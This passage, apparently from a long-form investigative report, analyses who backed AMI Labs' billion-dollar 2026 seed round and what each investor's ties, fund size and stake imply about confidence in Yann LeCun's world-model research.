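Cathay Innovation opened in Paris in 2015 and has invested in more than 120 start-ups, including the American online bank Chime, the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo and Owkin, which applies AI to medical research. Cathay also introduces its start-ups to large corporations, which could help AMI find the industrial partners its plan depends on.

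Denis Barrier, Cathay's chief executive, gave a more personal reason in the launch announcement that Cathay Capital posted. He said his firm had backed LeBrun at Nabla "from the early days", and that their first discussion of AMI "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who trusted each other. He also called world models a fundamental shift in AI and liked that AMI had European roots and a global reach from the start.

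Barrier's remark doesn't mean Cathay skipped its checks, which few firms would describe in a press release anyway. But an investor who starts from deep trust has less reason to ask the awkward questions that founders have to answer in a pitch. The hardest questions about AMI also concern LeCun's science, and years of working with LeBrun would have taught Cathay little about that.

In those years, Cathay did see how LeBrun runs a company. Nabla's AI assistant listens to medical appointments and helps doctors with their notes. By June 2025 more than 130 healthcare organisations were using it, and Nabla (2025) announced that its revenue had grown fivefold in six months. Nabla raised $70 million that June. HV Capital led the round, and Cathay, already a shareholder, also invested.

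HV's stake in Nabla is therefore well documented, but its size is not public. Nabla was valued at $180 million in January 2024, and in *Clinical AI startup Nabla to focus on agentic automation after raising $70M* (2025), SiliconANGLE expected the new valuation to be higher. If Nabla was worth at least $180 million before the round, the $70 million bought at most 28% of the company. HV shared that with four other investors, so its holding must be smaller.

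LeCun was also a shareholder in Nabla, according to TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation*, and had advised the company. AMI's chairman, its chief executive and two of its lead investors therefore all had an interest in the same medical software business before AMI existed.

LeBrun stepped down as Nabla's chief executive in December 2025, only six months after HV invested. Nabla's board supported the move. In return, Nabla got "privileged access" to AMI's world models, according to another TechCrunch article, *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. LeBrun stayed on as Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist.

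This gave HV and Cathay reasons to buy shares in AMI that had little to do with JEPA. They had backed LeBrun and were about to lose most of his time, so a stake in AMI let them profit from his work there. If AMI's models proved useful in medicine, their Nabla shares would also gain value. Neither firm has described its decision this way, but both would have needed a little less confidence in world models than an investor with no stake in Nabla.

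LeCun's position is more awkward, because he chairs AMI, which grants the privileged access, and has invested in Nabla, which receives it. An AMI shareholder with no stake in Nabla might reasonably ask what Nabla pays for that access, but the terms are not public. The arrangement probably matters little to AMI while it has no products, but it could matter more if medicine became one of its main markets.

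Nabla also connects LeBrun to 20VC, a venture firm that joined the round without leading it. The French Tech Journal traces 20VC's investment to its partner Julien Codorniou, who met LeBrun about 20 years ago and invested in Nabla at its earliest stage.

However, Highland Europe, DST Global and former Apple executive Tony Fadell's Build Collective also invested in Nabla's 2025 round, but do not appear on AMI's list or in the French Tech Journal's tracker. They may have had no offer, or no fund suited to such a deal, so their absence doesn't show that they doubted AMI. But it does show that investing in Nabla didn't automatically lead to investing in AMI. Counting only the firms that followed LeBrun could overstate how persuasive he was.

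Nabla's growth is decent evidence that LeBrun can turn AI research into software that hospitals will buy. AMI will need that skill, though probably not for a few years. Nabla's growth doesn't support LeCun's alternative to LLMs, because Nabla's assistant runs on a specialised LLM.

Cathay and HV both had experience of LeBrun, so their decisions to invest were also not fully independent. In the earlier example, in which AMI started with a 10% chance of success, two independent decisions would raise the estimate to 20%. If both firms relied mainly on their experience of LeBrun, the estimate should stay closer to 14%, the figure for a single decision.

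### HV Capital's European argument

In HV Capital's *World Models*, Alexander Joël-Carbonell, the partner who had praised Nabla's founders when HV invested in their company, gives a broader reason for investing. He argues that American technology companies dominate LLMs, but that world models are "Europe's chance to play a global role" as a counterweight to the United States and Asia. He thinks European researchers who left for large American companies are coming home to work on something new.

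Joël-Carbonell goes further and says world models feel like "a predominantly European phenomenon", which is hard to reconcile with the American competition. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's American company, raised $230 million at a $1 billion valuation in August 2024, more than a year before AMI began. Runway is also American, and so is Google, which owns London-based DeepMind.

AMI is only partly European. The French Tech Journal places LeBrun, Pascale Fung and Laurent Solly in Paris, but Saining Xie works in New York and Michael Rabbat in Montreal, while LeCun splits his time between Paris and New York. A European fund may well prefer a company based in Paris, and European customers may too, but those preferences don't make JEPA more likely to work.

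HV's article is more useful on what investors are betting on. It describes AMI as a bet that LLMs' lack of physical experience is a permanent limitation. Its examples are robots that fail outside the setting engineers programmed them for, and self-driving cars that struggle on another country's roads. These problems are real, but they don't show that LLMs or generative world models could never solve them.

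Joël-Carbonell also points to AMI's hires, who he says all had excellent pay at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook and did not join for the money. "All" is an exaggeration, since the French Tech Journal's list of staff includes people from the Singaporean group Sea and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Still, their decision to join may be better evidence than HV's own investment, because an experienced AI researcher probably understands JEPA better than any venture firm does and risks their career by picking the wrong approach.

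The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers gave up. AMI can afford high salaries now, and start-ups usually give new employees shares, which would be worth a lot if the company did well. A researcher might also join for the chance to work with LeCun, whatever the odds of commercial success.

HV has not published the amount it invested or the size of the fund it used, so we don't know how much it risked. If it raised some of the money specially for this deal, as YPOG's description of its work might suggest, the cost to HV's main funds could be small. HV has some relevant experience. NeuronFeed's *HV Capital*, a page that tracks AI investments, lists Neura Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, among HV's holdings. Robot makers might one day use AMI's models, and HV could ask Neura what it needs.

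### Greycroft's bet on the team

Of the four firms, Greycroft seems the most likely to have judged the company independently. In their launch-day article, co-founder Dana Settle and her colleague Conor Deveney mention no earlier work with any of the founders. They say LeBrun impressed them in "one of our earliest meetings", which suggests they got to know him while considering the deal.

They also write that, although they believe in AMI's thesis, "our conviction stems from the dynamism of this ambitious team". They credit LeCun with shaping modern AI and with arguing for years that prediction alone is not enough. They valued LeBrun's experience from three earlier companies and his clear idea of the order in which to turn research into products.

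Venture capital firms often back founders over ideas, which is sensible when a company may change its plans. But this limits what outsiders can learn from the investment. Greycroft could think that LeCun and LeBrun would build something valuable even if JEPA disappointed, perhaps by adopting another method. That would be a fairly natural view, since AMI had told investors in its presentation that its method was not settled.

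The firm's usual investments are not closely related to world models. Los Angeles Business Journal's *LA500 2025* (2025) describes its focus as software, including AI infrastructure, along with sustainability and consumer brands. Settle herself tends to invest in consumer brands. Greycroft's *Dana Settle* lists the wellness company Goop, the cosmetics company Merit Beauty and the online grocer Thrive Market among her investments, and the dating app Bumble among her past successes.

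The main exception is Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Draftboard's business directory entry, *Dana Settle*, also lists her as a member of its board, so she has some experience of overseeing a company whose research is expensive. But Stability AI makes generative models, so Greycroft has now invested in both LeCun's approach and the one he argues against. That is a reasonable way to spread risk, and another reason not to treat its stake in AMI as a firm prediction that his approach will win.

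Greycroft hasn't published how much it invested. If it put in about $58 million, the equivalent of Hiro's €50 million, that would be roughly 3% of the $2 billion it manages, or nearly 6% of the $1 billion that Draftboard says Greycroft raised in April 2023. That would be a serious investment, but losing it wouldn't threaten the firm's survival.

Greycroft did not decide in isolation either. TechCrunch's article on the people behind AMI cited a Bloomberg report that Greycroft, Cathay and Hiro were all in talks with the company, so each probably knew of the others' interest well before the deal closed. Some investors in the round also shared a law firm, Gide, which advised several prominent American and European investors but does not name them. However, Gide used three separate teams, and its checks would have covered contracts rather than neural networks.

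Neither Greycroft nor AMI appears to have confirmed Settle's reported board seat. If the report is correct, the founders gave the seat to the lead investor with the fewest known ties to them. That would be mildly reassuring for other shareholders, because a director with few ties to the founders is better placed to challenge them.

She would have little power to overrule them. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* records that AMI changed its articles of association in December 2025 to divide its one million shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten votes each. The founders presumably hold most of the preference shares, since the first known sale to outside investors came three months later.

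Assuming the March round left this arrangement in place and gave the new investors one vote per share, their 22.7% stake in AMI would carry less than 3% of the votes if all the earlier shares had ten votes each, and about 5% if only half did. Any vetoes in their contracts would then matter far more than their votes.

### Hiro Capital and its adviser

Hiro Capital has disclosed more about its investment than any other co-lead and has the closest ties to AMI. It started in 2018 as an investor in game studios and esports, and its core investment team has about ten people. Hiro says it usually invests from Series A to Series C, the rounds that follow a seed round. AMI's seed round was earlier than that, though few companies raise a billion dollars even in the later rounds.

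AMI fits Hiro's view of where technology is heading. Luke Alvarez, Hiro's managing partner, told Tech.eu that computing was moving off screens and into the physical world, and that AI would move from language into manufacturing, logistics and transport. He said Hiro would probably not back another world model company and was more interested in businesses that would use such models. He saw little opportunity in new competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic "at this point", but he seems to think those two companies are too far ahead rather than that LLMs have failed.

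Hiro's connection to LeCun came through Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs before he joined the firm. Alvarez said Clegg brought LeCun, an old friend, "into our orbit and our advisory board". Clegg also believes that Europe produces good research but lacks investors willing to take risks on it. When Hiro invested, he said the chance to build world models in Europe had made the firm more enthusiastic.

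LeCun had ties to Hiro Capital before it announced its investment in AMI. He confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, as Smith reported. On 10 December Hiro announced that Clegg had become a general partner and that LeCun had joined the advisory board of its new fund, Hiro III. Solly, still Meta's vice-president for Europe, was also a member of the advisory board. Capacity's *AI titan Yann LeCun and ex-deputy PM Nick Clegg, team up* (2025), published the next day, mentioned LeCun's plans for AMI. The price he was seeking became public a week later, and Hiro announced its investment in March.

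Alvarez said that Hiro's relationship with LeCun gave it "an early heads up" that he was leaving Meta to start a company. LeCun's departure had been public for three weeks when Hiro announced his appointment as an adviser, so if the warning was early, the relationship must have begun before Hiro's announcement. Hiro probably recruited LeCun knowing that he was about to start a company, and Alvarez said openly that it wanted "an opportunity to invest in that and maybe lead it."

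Hiro then invested €50 million, the usual maximum and a very large amount for its size. It was the new fund's first investment. If AMI fails and the fund reaches its €500 million target, the other €450 million will have to grow 3.3-fold for Hiro's investors to triple their money. If AMI reaches $100 billion, Hiro's stake could repay the entire fund, assuming the same dilution as earlier.

The stake could also turn out to be more than a tenth of the fund. Alvarez spoke of "really good demand" from institutions and sovereign wealth funds, but did not say how much they had committed. If Hiro raised only €300 million, AMI would account for a sixth of the fund.

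A favourable reading is that Hiro knew more than most investors and acted on it. Through Clegg, it could learn how LeCun and Solly had worked at Meta and why they were leaving. It also had time to think about the company before the price became public. Since it still risked a tenth of its fund, it presumably liked what it learned.

But Hiro's known advantage was early access to the founders, and learning early that a famous scientist is starting a company is not evidence that his theory is right. Hiro's other advisers might have given a second opinion. They included Paul Newman, the founder of the Oxford Robotics Institute, and Hannah Gladman, who works on strategy at Google DeepMind, although DeepMind is one of AMI's rivals. Hiro has not said whether it consulted either of them.

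The less favourable reading is that Hiro had a conflict of interest. According to Tech.eu, its advisers are there partly to help it find promising companies. One of those advisers, LeCun, was also chairman of AMI, which was selling shares to Hiro. Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, was in much the same position.

Hiro's investors would have the most to lose if the relationship led the firm to overpay or ask too few questions. AMI's other shareholders could lose if LeCun gave Hiro a place in the round that a more useful investor would have filled. LeCun's incentives would also depend on whether Hiro pays him or gives him a share of its profits, neither of which is public. With a profit share, he would benefit from a lower price for AMI's shares as a Hiro adviser, but from a higher price as an AMI shareholder.

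The price was probably not the problem. AMI was already seeking a valuation of about €3 billion in December, and four other co-leads invested in the same round. Hiro supplied less than 6% of the money, so it is unlikely to have set the price by itself. The other co-leads' participation is weaker evidence that Hiro should have invested at all, because they had different funds to protect and two of them had their own ties to LeBrun.

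Hiro disclosed the relationship when it announced the deal, saying it was "delighted" that LeCun and Solly were on its advisory board, and anyone who joined the fund after March could have known about the investment beforehand. A firm with such a conflict would normally also keep the advisers out of its decision, and might ask a committee of its limited partners to approve the deal. Hiro may have done both, but it does not appear to have explained publicly how it handled the conflict. Speaking to Tech.eu, Alvarez described the connection purely as an advantage.

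Besides AMI shares, the deal gave Hiro a lead role in Europe's largest seed round, which it could show to the institutions it was asking for hundreds of millions of euros. "We get amazing AI entrepreneurs who want to work with us because of Yann," Alvarez said. If Hiro charges the standard 2% annual fee, every extra €100 million it raised as a result would bring in €2 million a year, however AMI performed.

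Both readings could be true. Hiro probably knew the founders better than a stranger would have, and it risked serious damage to its fund, so its confidence was likely sincere. It is much harder to say how confident Hiro would have been without LeCun's friendship with Clegg or the benefits of LeCun's name.

### LeCun's links to other funds

Like Hiro, another investor in the round had AMI founders among its advisers. Alpha Intelligence Capital's *Team power* lists both LeCun and Fung as advisers and states that its advisers help with diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying shares. Two such scientists would be a great help in judging the technology of most AI start-ups, but in this case they were founders of the company the firm had to judge.

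That page still lists LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, so he and Fung may have stopped advising the firm before AMI's round. Alpha Intelligence Capital did not co-lead the round and has not disclosed how much it invested. Even so, AMI's list of 26 names includes two venture firms that had publicly presented LeCun as an adviser, and outsiders should not treat either firm's investment as a fully independent judgment of his research.

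LeCun has since taken on other roles in venture capital, one of them only briefly. *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026) reports that a new firm, Extelligence Invest, presented him as a partner on 10 July 2026. Within about eight hours, its website was offline, LeCun had withdrawn and the firm had dropped the fund, because of "exclusive relationships" with other funds that nobody has identified.

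The report of LeCun's appointment had some basis. Sifted's reporter had checked his involvement with his spokesperson before publishing the story, and a draft of Extelligence Invest's website called him a "Non-Managing General Partner". The draft still described him as Meta's chief AI scientist months after he had left, which suggests the firm had not kept in close touch with him. LeCun later blamed the episode on a miscommunication.

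LeCun, who remains AMI's chairman, joined another new firm, 224 Ventures, in August. It manages more than $100 million, and its other partners are Shaun Johnson, who runs it, and Oriol Vinyals, formerly a technical leader of Google's Gemini models. *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm invests between $1 million and $5 million at a time in start-ups worth less than $100 million, and does not lead rounds.

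Neither firm can have influenced who led AMI's round, which had closed months earlier. AMI was worth about 45 times 224's limit, too much to qualify for the firm's early-stage fund. A conflict is more likely over new companies. 224 is interested in robotics and in researchers who build their own AI models, so LeCun may see the plans of start-ups that could become AMI's customers or competitors.

Stanciuc reports that the partners of 224 have agreed to invest only through the firm, which should at least make LeCun's future dealings easier to follow. Advising another fund is different from investing through it, however, and Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund — then quit. What happened?*, still described him as an adviser to Hiro shortly after the Extelligence episode.

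## What do the individual backers, from Jeff Bezos to United Founders, add?

Bezos Expeditions is the only one of the five co-leads of AMI's round that invests one person's fortune. The French Tech Journal also lists Jeff Bezos as an investor in his own name, but this makes little difference because Bezos Expeditions invests his money too.

The four venture firms answer to their limited partners, and their funds eventually have to sell what they own, but a family office has neither constraint. Bezos can therefore wait if AMI's research runs five years late. He founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, in 2000, and it first reached orbit in 2025. He paid for it himself by selling Amazon shares, according to GeekWire (2026).

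This freedom also makes his stake harder to interpret. A venture firm that loses its investors' money will struggle to raise another fund, but Bezos doesn't need to persuade anyone to back him. The Bezos Expeditions website lists its start-ups alongside the recovery of old rocket engines and a clock meant to run for 10,000 years, so profit is clearly not its only concern. F4 Fund's *Bezos Expeditions Research* describes an investor with no typical cheque size and no fixed preference for young or mature companies.

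Bezos has not disclosed what he paid for his AMI shares. If he matched Hiro Capital's €50 million (about $58 million) and has a fortune of around $200 billion, he spent about 0.03% of his wealth, equivalent to $290 for a household with $1 million.

### Bezos's other bets on the physical world

Bezos was already running an AI company of his own when he invested in AMI. Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reported in November 2025 that he had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, now called Prometheus. He shares the job with the scientist Vik Bajaj. The company is building what Bezos calls an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools for designing and manufacturing physical objects, from chips to bridges.

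Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in its first large funding round, with Bezos as the biggest backer. In June 2026 it raised another $12 billion from investors including JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Bezos, at a valuation of about $41 billion, roughly nine times AMI's post-money valuation. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) still gave the $41 billion figure on 20 November. The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026) puts the total raised at about $14.5 billion.

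Bezos has also backed many other companies that apply AI to the physical world. Before the AMI deal, his family office had invested in Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and Field AI, which all make robot software. It made five AI investments in June 2026 alone, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Family Office Accelerates AI Bets*. The table lists AMI with those five investments and the robot maker Figure, which raised a round in 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

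| Company | What it is building | Round | Valuation | Bezos's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Human-like robots | About $675 million, February 2024 | About $2 billion, pre-money | $100 million |
| AMI | World models | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion, pre-money | Unknown |
| Prometheus | AI tools for engineering | $12 billion, June 2026 | About $41 billion | Unknown |
| Flourish | AI models inspired by the brain | $500 million, June 2026 | $2.5 billion | Close to $100 million |
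| CuspAI | AI models for chemistry | $400 million, June 2026 | $2.6 billion | Unknown |
| Generalist | Robots for complex tasks | $400 million, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| General Intuition | World models and models that act | $320 million, June 2026 | $2.3 billion | Unknown |

If Bezos also put $100 million into AMI, he supplied just under 10% of the round and owns about 2.2% of the company. That would make him a larger shareholder than Hiro, but the investment would still be small compared with Prometheus.

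Three months after co-leading AMI's round, Bezos was also funding General Intuition, which uses the approach AMI was set up to replace. General Intuition trains its models on clips of people playing video games, labelled with the players' actions, and says it wants its world models "to generate infinite training environments". LeCun objects that generative world models produce detail a planner doesn't need.

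Jeff Bezos also funds companies built on LLMs. His family office lists among its investments the AI search company Perplexity and Contextual AI, which adapts LLMs for businesses. He is also the founder and one of the largest shareholders of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic.

Bezos doesn't appear to have said publicly why he backed AMI, but he has made an argument similar to LeCun's in support of Prometheus. 宇航猿 reports that he told a conference on 17 November that reading a thousand books about gymnastics would still leave him a terrible gymnast, and that nobody can learn engineering from reading alone. His argument is close to the narrow claim that LLMs are a poor fit for physical data, but it doesn't favour JEPA over any other way of learning from that data.

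All this suggests that AMI was one of several competing companies Bezos has backed because he seems confident that AI for the physical world will be valuable. The best argument for reading more into his stake is that he already had a well-funded company in a neighbouring field, Prometheus, and would have had less reason to invest in AMI if he had thought Prometheus could do everything AMI proposed. But the stake is only 0.03% of his fortune, so it costs him very little to cover the possibility that he is wrong about Prometheus.

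Bezos could also have reasons to invest that don't depend on AMI's success. Bajaj's favourite example of a Prometheus project is designing a jet engine, while AMI hopes to predict how machines like engines behave once they are running. Prometheus could become AMI's customer, or its competitor if either company expands. Bezos has said that Prometheus may buy parts of companies that could benefit from its technology, and some of those companies might want AMI's models too. As a shareholder, he may hear about AMI's progress before others in the industry, although nobody has reported that he has a board seat or special rights to information.

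Bezos is better informed than most of the round's investors. He has spent time since late 2024 with researchers who work on physical AI, and he has no known earlier tie to AMI's founders. However, Bezos Expeditions was missing from the list of likely investors that Becher published in late February. It may have joined after other co-leads had settled the terms, or reporters may not have known about it.

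### Schmidt, Cuban, Breyer, the Berners-Lees and Leslie

AMI named seven other individuals at the launch. One is the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. The other six are Eric Schmidt, Mark Cuban, Jim Breyer, Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee, and Mark Leslie, and none of them appears to have said publicly why they invested or how much.

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, long before Saining Xie worked at Google DeepMind, and he has no known business tie to AMI's founders. His portfolio looks a bit like a smaller version of Bezos's. He invested in Anthropic's first large round in 2021, and his family office, Hillspire, joined Bezos in General Intuition's $320 million round, according to Family Wealth Report. Schmidt has therefore backed an LLM company, a generative world model company and AMI. He probably understands AI better than most private investors, but his investments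 don't show which of the three approaches he prefers.

Breyer has the clearest link to Meta, where all of AMI's founders once worked. He led the venture firm Accel's investment in Facebook in 2005 and sat on the company's board until 2013, leaving a few months before LeCun arrived. He could easily have asked people at Meta about LeCun, though there is no evidence that he did.

Cuban made his fortune by selling the internet broadcaster Broadcast.com to Yahoo in 1999, and became famous as an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*. He has no known tie to LeCun. He was an early backer of Synthesia, which uses generative AI to make videos of talking presenters, so he doesn't avoid generative models on principle.

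Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 and won the Turing Award for 2016. LeCun shared the award for 2018, but that is only a weak connection between them. His expertise is in how computers exchange information, which gives Berners-Lee no special insight into whether JEPA works. Rosemary Berners-Lee, also known as Rosemary Leith, co-founded the World Wide Web Foundation with him.

Even less is known about Leslie's part in the deal. The French Tech Journal describes him only as a technology investor. He is probably the Mark Leslie who was founding chief executive of the American company Veritas Software, but AMI doesn't identify him further.

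Private investors rarely publish all their holdings, so it is unclear whether Cuban, Breyer, the Berners-Lees or Leslie also own shares in LLM companies. Their reasons for backing AMI and the amounts they invested are also unknown. Tim Berners-Lee's name would look just as impressive in the announcement whether the couple had invested €50,000 or €5 million. The presence of these investors is therefore very weak evidence about AMI's technology.

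### How United Founders got into a billion-dollar round

United Founders, a venture fund that launched in November 2025, is much less famous, but its backers have published more about how it works. Vít Horký, who sold the Czech software company Brand Embassy in 2019, started the fund with Jakub Havrlant, the founder of the Czech asset manager Rockaway Capital. Maxime Paradis, the fund's managing partner in Paris and Zurich, announced the AMI investment.

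United Founders had raised €30 million of a planned €80 million when it launched, according to Sifted's *Quantum Systems, Rohlik join 100+ top execs in new €80m fund* (2025). Its community has more than 100 founders and executives from 26 countries, but only 31 of them had invested, while the others had promised to mentor the start-ups it backs. Horký and Rockaway committed €17 million, according to Rockaway Capital's *United Founders is committing €80 million and thousands of founder hours* (2025). If all of that counted towards the first €30 million, everyone else had supplied at most €13 million.

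The fund pools its investors' money, so each of them owns a small part of every company it backs. It writes cheques of up to €1 million. If it stayed at €30 million and invested the full €1 million in AMI, a member who had put in €100,000 would have about €3,300 invested in AMI, before fees.

That €1 million would be 0.11% of AMI's round and would buy about 0.026% of the company. In an ordinary start-up with a post-money valuation of €10 million, the same cheque would buy 10%, nearly 400 times as much. The investment would still matter to United Founders. If AMI became worth $100 billion, with the same dilution as in the earlier example, the fund would get back €11 million, more than a third of its first €30 million. If AMI failed, the fund would lose about 3% of that €30 million.

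AMI was also an odd choice for United Founders because the fund had promised to find start-ups "months before other investors even bother", yet the Financial Times had reported AMI's fundraising and likely valuation three months before the deal. The fund advertises a system for giving start-ups feedback within 72 hours, with help from its community. That is little time to examine a new approach to AI, though the fund has not said whether it assessed AMI this way.

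Its public case for investing is mostly about Europe. Rockaway Capital's *United Founders part of a historic milestone* (2026) presents the deal as a bet on Europe's "technological pride" and on infrastructure that doesn't depend on American technology giants. That's a strange description of a round that included Nvidia and was co-led by Jeff Bezos's family office. The statement mentions that AMI works on world models, but gives no reason to think LeCun's version will beat the others.

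Rockaway also points out that United Founders was the only investor from Central and Eastern Europe. Rockaway has reason to advertise this because the fund was still seeking money. Rockaway Capital's page about the fund, *United Founders*, is labelled "Open for investment". A small stake in a famous company can help a new fund attract investors long before anyone knows whether the stake was a good investment.

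### Pooling money for a single deal

Paradis also runs Paradise Club, which European Angel Summit's *Maxime Paradis* describes as a syndicate of more than 1,400 founders and investors. Members of a syndicate choose which deals to join, whereas a fund's managers choose for all its investors. Hopohopo's *Paradise Club Overview* says members can invest from €1,000 and the club usually puts between €50,000 and €500,000 into each start-up. There is no sign that the club invested in AMI, but its figures show how people with modest sums can enter a very large round.

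Small investors usually pool their money through a special-purpose vehicle. Suppose 200 people want to invest €2,500 each in AMI. AMI would not want to send documents to 200 extra shareholders and collect their signatures, so the organiser sets up a company. The 200 people buy shares in that company, which uses the €500,000 to buy AMI shares. AMI then deals with one shareholder, through which the 200 people indirectly own a stake in AMI.

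Investors also use these vehicles to hold shares in other sought-after private companies. Family Wealth Report describes research that found a few exchange-traded funds, which the public can buy on the stock market, held part of their SpaceX investment this way.

Organisers often take about 20% of any profit. If AMI's shares rose 11-fold, the €500,000 would become €5.5 million, a profit of €5 million. The organiser would receive €1 million and the 200 members would share the other €4.5 million. If AMI failed, the members would lose their whole investment and the organiser would lose only what they had personally put in. An organiser can therefore promote a deal enthusiastically without having much confidence in it. Hopohopo reports that Paradis personally invests in every start-up he presents to his club, which reduces this problem, though how much depends on the amount he invests.

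Nobody has publicly identified a special-purpose vehicle among AMI's shareholders, although HV Capital may have used one. If there are any, more people have money in AMI than it has shareholders.

### The smaller venture funds

Small investors reached AMI in several ways. Julien Codorniou of 20VC already knew Alexandre LeBrun. Serena, a French fund that invests in new technology, had a looser connection, which the French Tech Journal traces to LeCun's LinkedIn posts about open-source software. Angels also introduced one another to AMI, as Simon Dawlat, who runs the marketing software company Batch, did for Adrien Aumont.

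AMI had more willing investors than it needed, but the founders had little to lose by accepting small cheques as well. Ten cheques of €1 million would add up to only 1.1% of the round, and each could bring AMI a supporter with useful contacts.

Daphni, which the tracker ranks as the round's second-largest French institutional investor, probably put in much more than United Founders, though it has not disclosed the amount. It invested through two vehicles, daphni Blue and Dastore. Its founder, Pierre-Éric Leibovici, said AMI could be the first European company to reach the scale of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, VKTR reports.

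An investor needs very little confidence in a success that large to justify investing. If AMI reached a value of $1 trillion after later share sales had halved the early investors' percentages, each early stake would grow about 110-fold. An investor would therefore break even on average with a 0.9% chance of success. Leibovici may think AMI's chances are far better than that, but "could" is consistent with both a small chance and a large one.

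The partners at C4 Ventures came closer to endorsing LeCun's science. Its founder, Pascal Cagni, said LeCun's work on predictive world models "opens a path beyond purely generative systems". Another partner, Valère Rames, praised AMI for "a genuine architectural shift beyond incremental LLM optimization". These statements are about the method, not just the founders or Europe, so they would be decent evidence that C4 believes in the science if it had invested a lot, but it has not disclosed the amount.

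Shorooq is another investor whose name gives little indication of whose money is at stake. The Abu Dhabi firm manages about $1 billion, and its backers include the sovereign wealth funds of Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. These states may have a tiny indirect interest in AMI, depending on which of Shorooq's funds made the investment. SceneNow presents Shorooq as the round's representative from the Middle East and North Africa, and Rockaway similarly presents United Founders as the representative from Central and Eastern Europe.

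Small investors tend to put the $1 billion in the headline of their announcements and leave out their own contribution, so a fund that invests €1 million can associate itself with the same record round as one that invests €50 million. United Founders, C4 and Shorooq all received this kind of publicity, though each may have supplied a very small part of the money.

Some small investors risked their own money. Bilal Baloch, a partner at Shorooq, and Sam Endacott, a partner at the London firm firstminute capital, invested personally as well as through their firms. This is slightly better evidence of confidence than a fund's investment alone, because a partner who loses a fund's money is mostly losing other people's. Aumont's stake, his biggest as an angel, may well have cost him more relative to his means than Bezos's did. Aumont founded a crowdfunding site and a night-train company, and he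 came to AMI through a friend's introduction. His investment is a sign of real enthusiasm, but he has no obvious way to judge the research.

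## What do Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung, Temasek and Sea want from AMI Labs?

Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, has suggested that industrial groups may have wanted to invest in the company because it was looking for industrial partners. AMI needs partners partly because much of the data it wants isn't on the internet. Chatbot developers can collect billions of web pages, but carmakers usually keep the readings from their machines to themselves.

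LeCun told Reuters that AMI's first target customers were organisations that run complex systems, such as manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies and drug makers, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). He told WIRED that AMI would work first with partners such as Toyota and Samsung, and then learn how to apply its technology more broadly (quoted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*). Toyota's venture arm and Samsung are both investors.

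Companies like these might buy AMI's shares to win a customer, to get useful technology or simply to make a profit. These aims require different degrees of faith in JEPA, LeCun's design for world models. A supplier earns money from AMI even if the research fails. A company that wants the technology needs something that works in its own factories or products, but could still lose money on the shares even if it gets that. An investor interested only in profit needs the shares to rise and may not care which method AMI ends up using.

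### Nvidia sells to AMI and competes with it

AMI will probably spend a large part of its money on computing, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use. World models are especially expensive to train because they learn from high-resolution video (Goldman, 2026: *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*). An Nvidia H200 chip can cost $40,000. At that price, 40% of AMI's $1.03 billion would buy about 10,300 chips. AMI may well rent computers instead, in which case the cloud company would keep some of the money.

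Suppliers' investments in their own customers have become controversial. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to install a huge number of Nvidia's systems. Critics called this circular because Nvidia's cash would go to a customer and come back as revenue, which could make demand for its chips look stronger than it was. They often compared Nvidia to Lucent, an American telecoms equipment maker that lent its customers billions of dollars in the late 1990s. When the dot-com boom ended, many of those customers could not repay the loans or place new orders.

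Nvidia's defenders reply that it mostly buys shares instead of lending, and that its biggest customers are cloud companies rich enough to pay for their own chips. They also argue that AI companies have real users, so the demand would exist anyway. The dispute depends on whether a customer would have bought the chips without the supplier's money, and whether it can keep buying them once the money runs out.

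AMI is far too small to affect Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia had sales of more than $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, so AMI's entire round equals less than two days of sales. But selling chips to AMI could make Nvidia's stake cheaper. Suppose Nvidia invested $50 million, AMI spent 40% of that on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept 70% of the price after production costs. Nvidia would get $14 million back, reducing the real cost of its stake to $36 million. In the earlier $100 billion example, Nvidia would then need about a 6.5% chance of success to break even, down from 9%.

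That calculation assumes AMI would have had $50 million less without Nvidia. But AMI seems to have had more willing investors than it needed, so another would probably have supplied the money, and AMI would have bought the same number of chips. If so, the investment brought Nvidia no extra sales, and the usual complaint about circular deals doesn't really apply.

A better commercial reason for Nvidia to invest is to stop laboratories from moving to other chips. Engineers adapt their software to the chips they use, and switching later can be slow and expensive. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's world model company, announced in September that it had agreed to join AMD, Nvidia's main rival (World Labs, 2026). The two companies had first worked together on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's chips. AMD is paying $8.2 billion, according to *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for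 $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026).

Nvidia was also a shareholder in World Labs, so a minority stake does not reliably keep a laboratory close. The stake is still cheap for a company of Nvidia's size, and it might give Nvidia early information about what the laboratory needs from future chips. There is no public sign that AMI promised to use Nvidia's chips in return for the investment, or that Nvidia offered it a discount.

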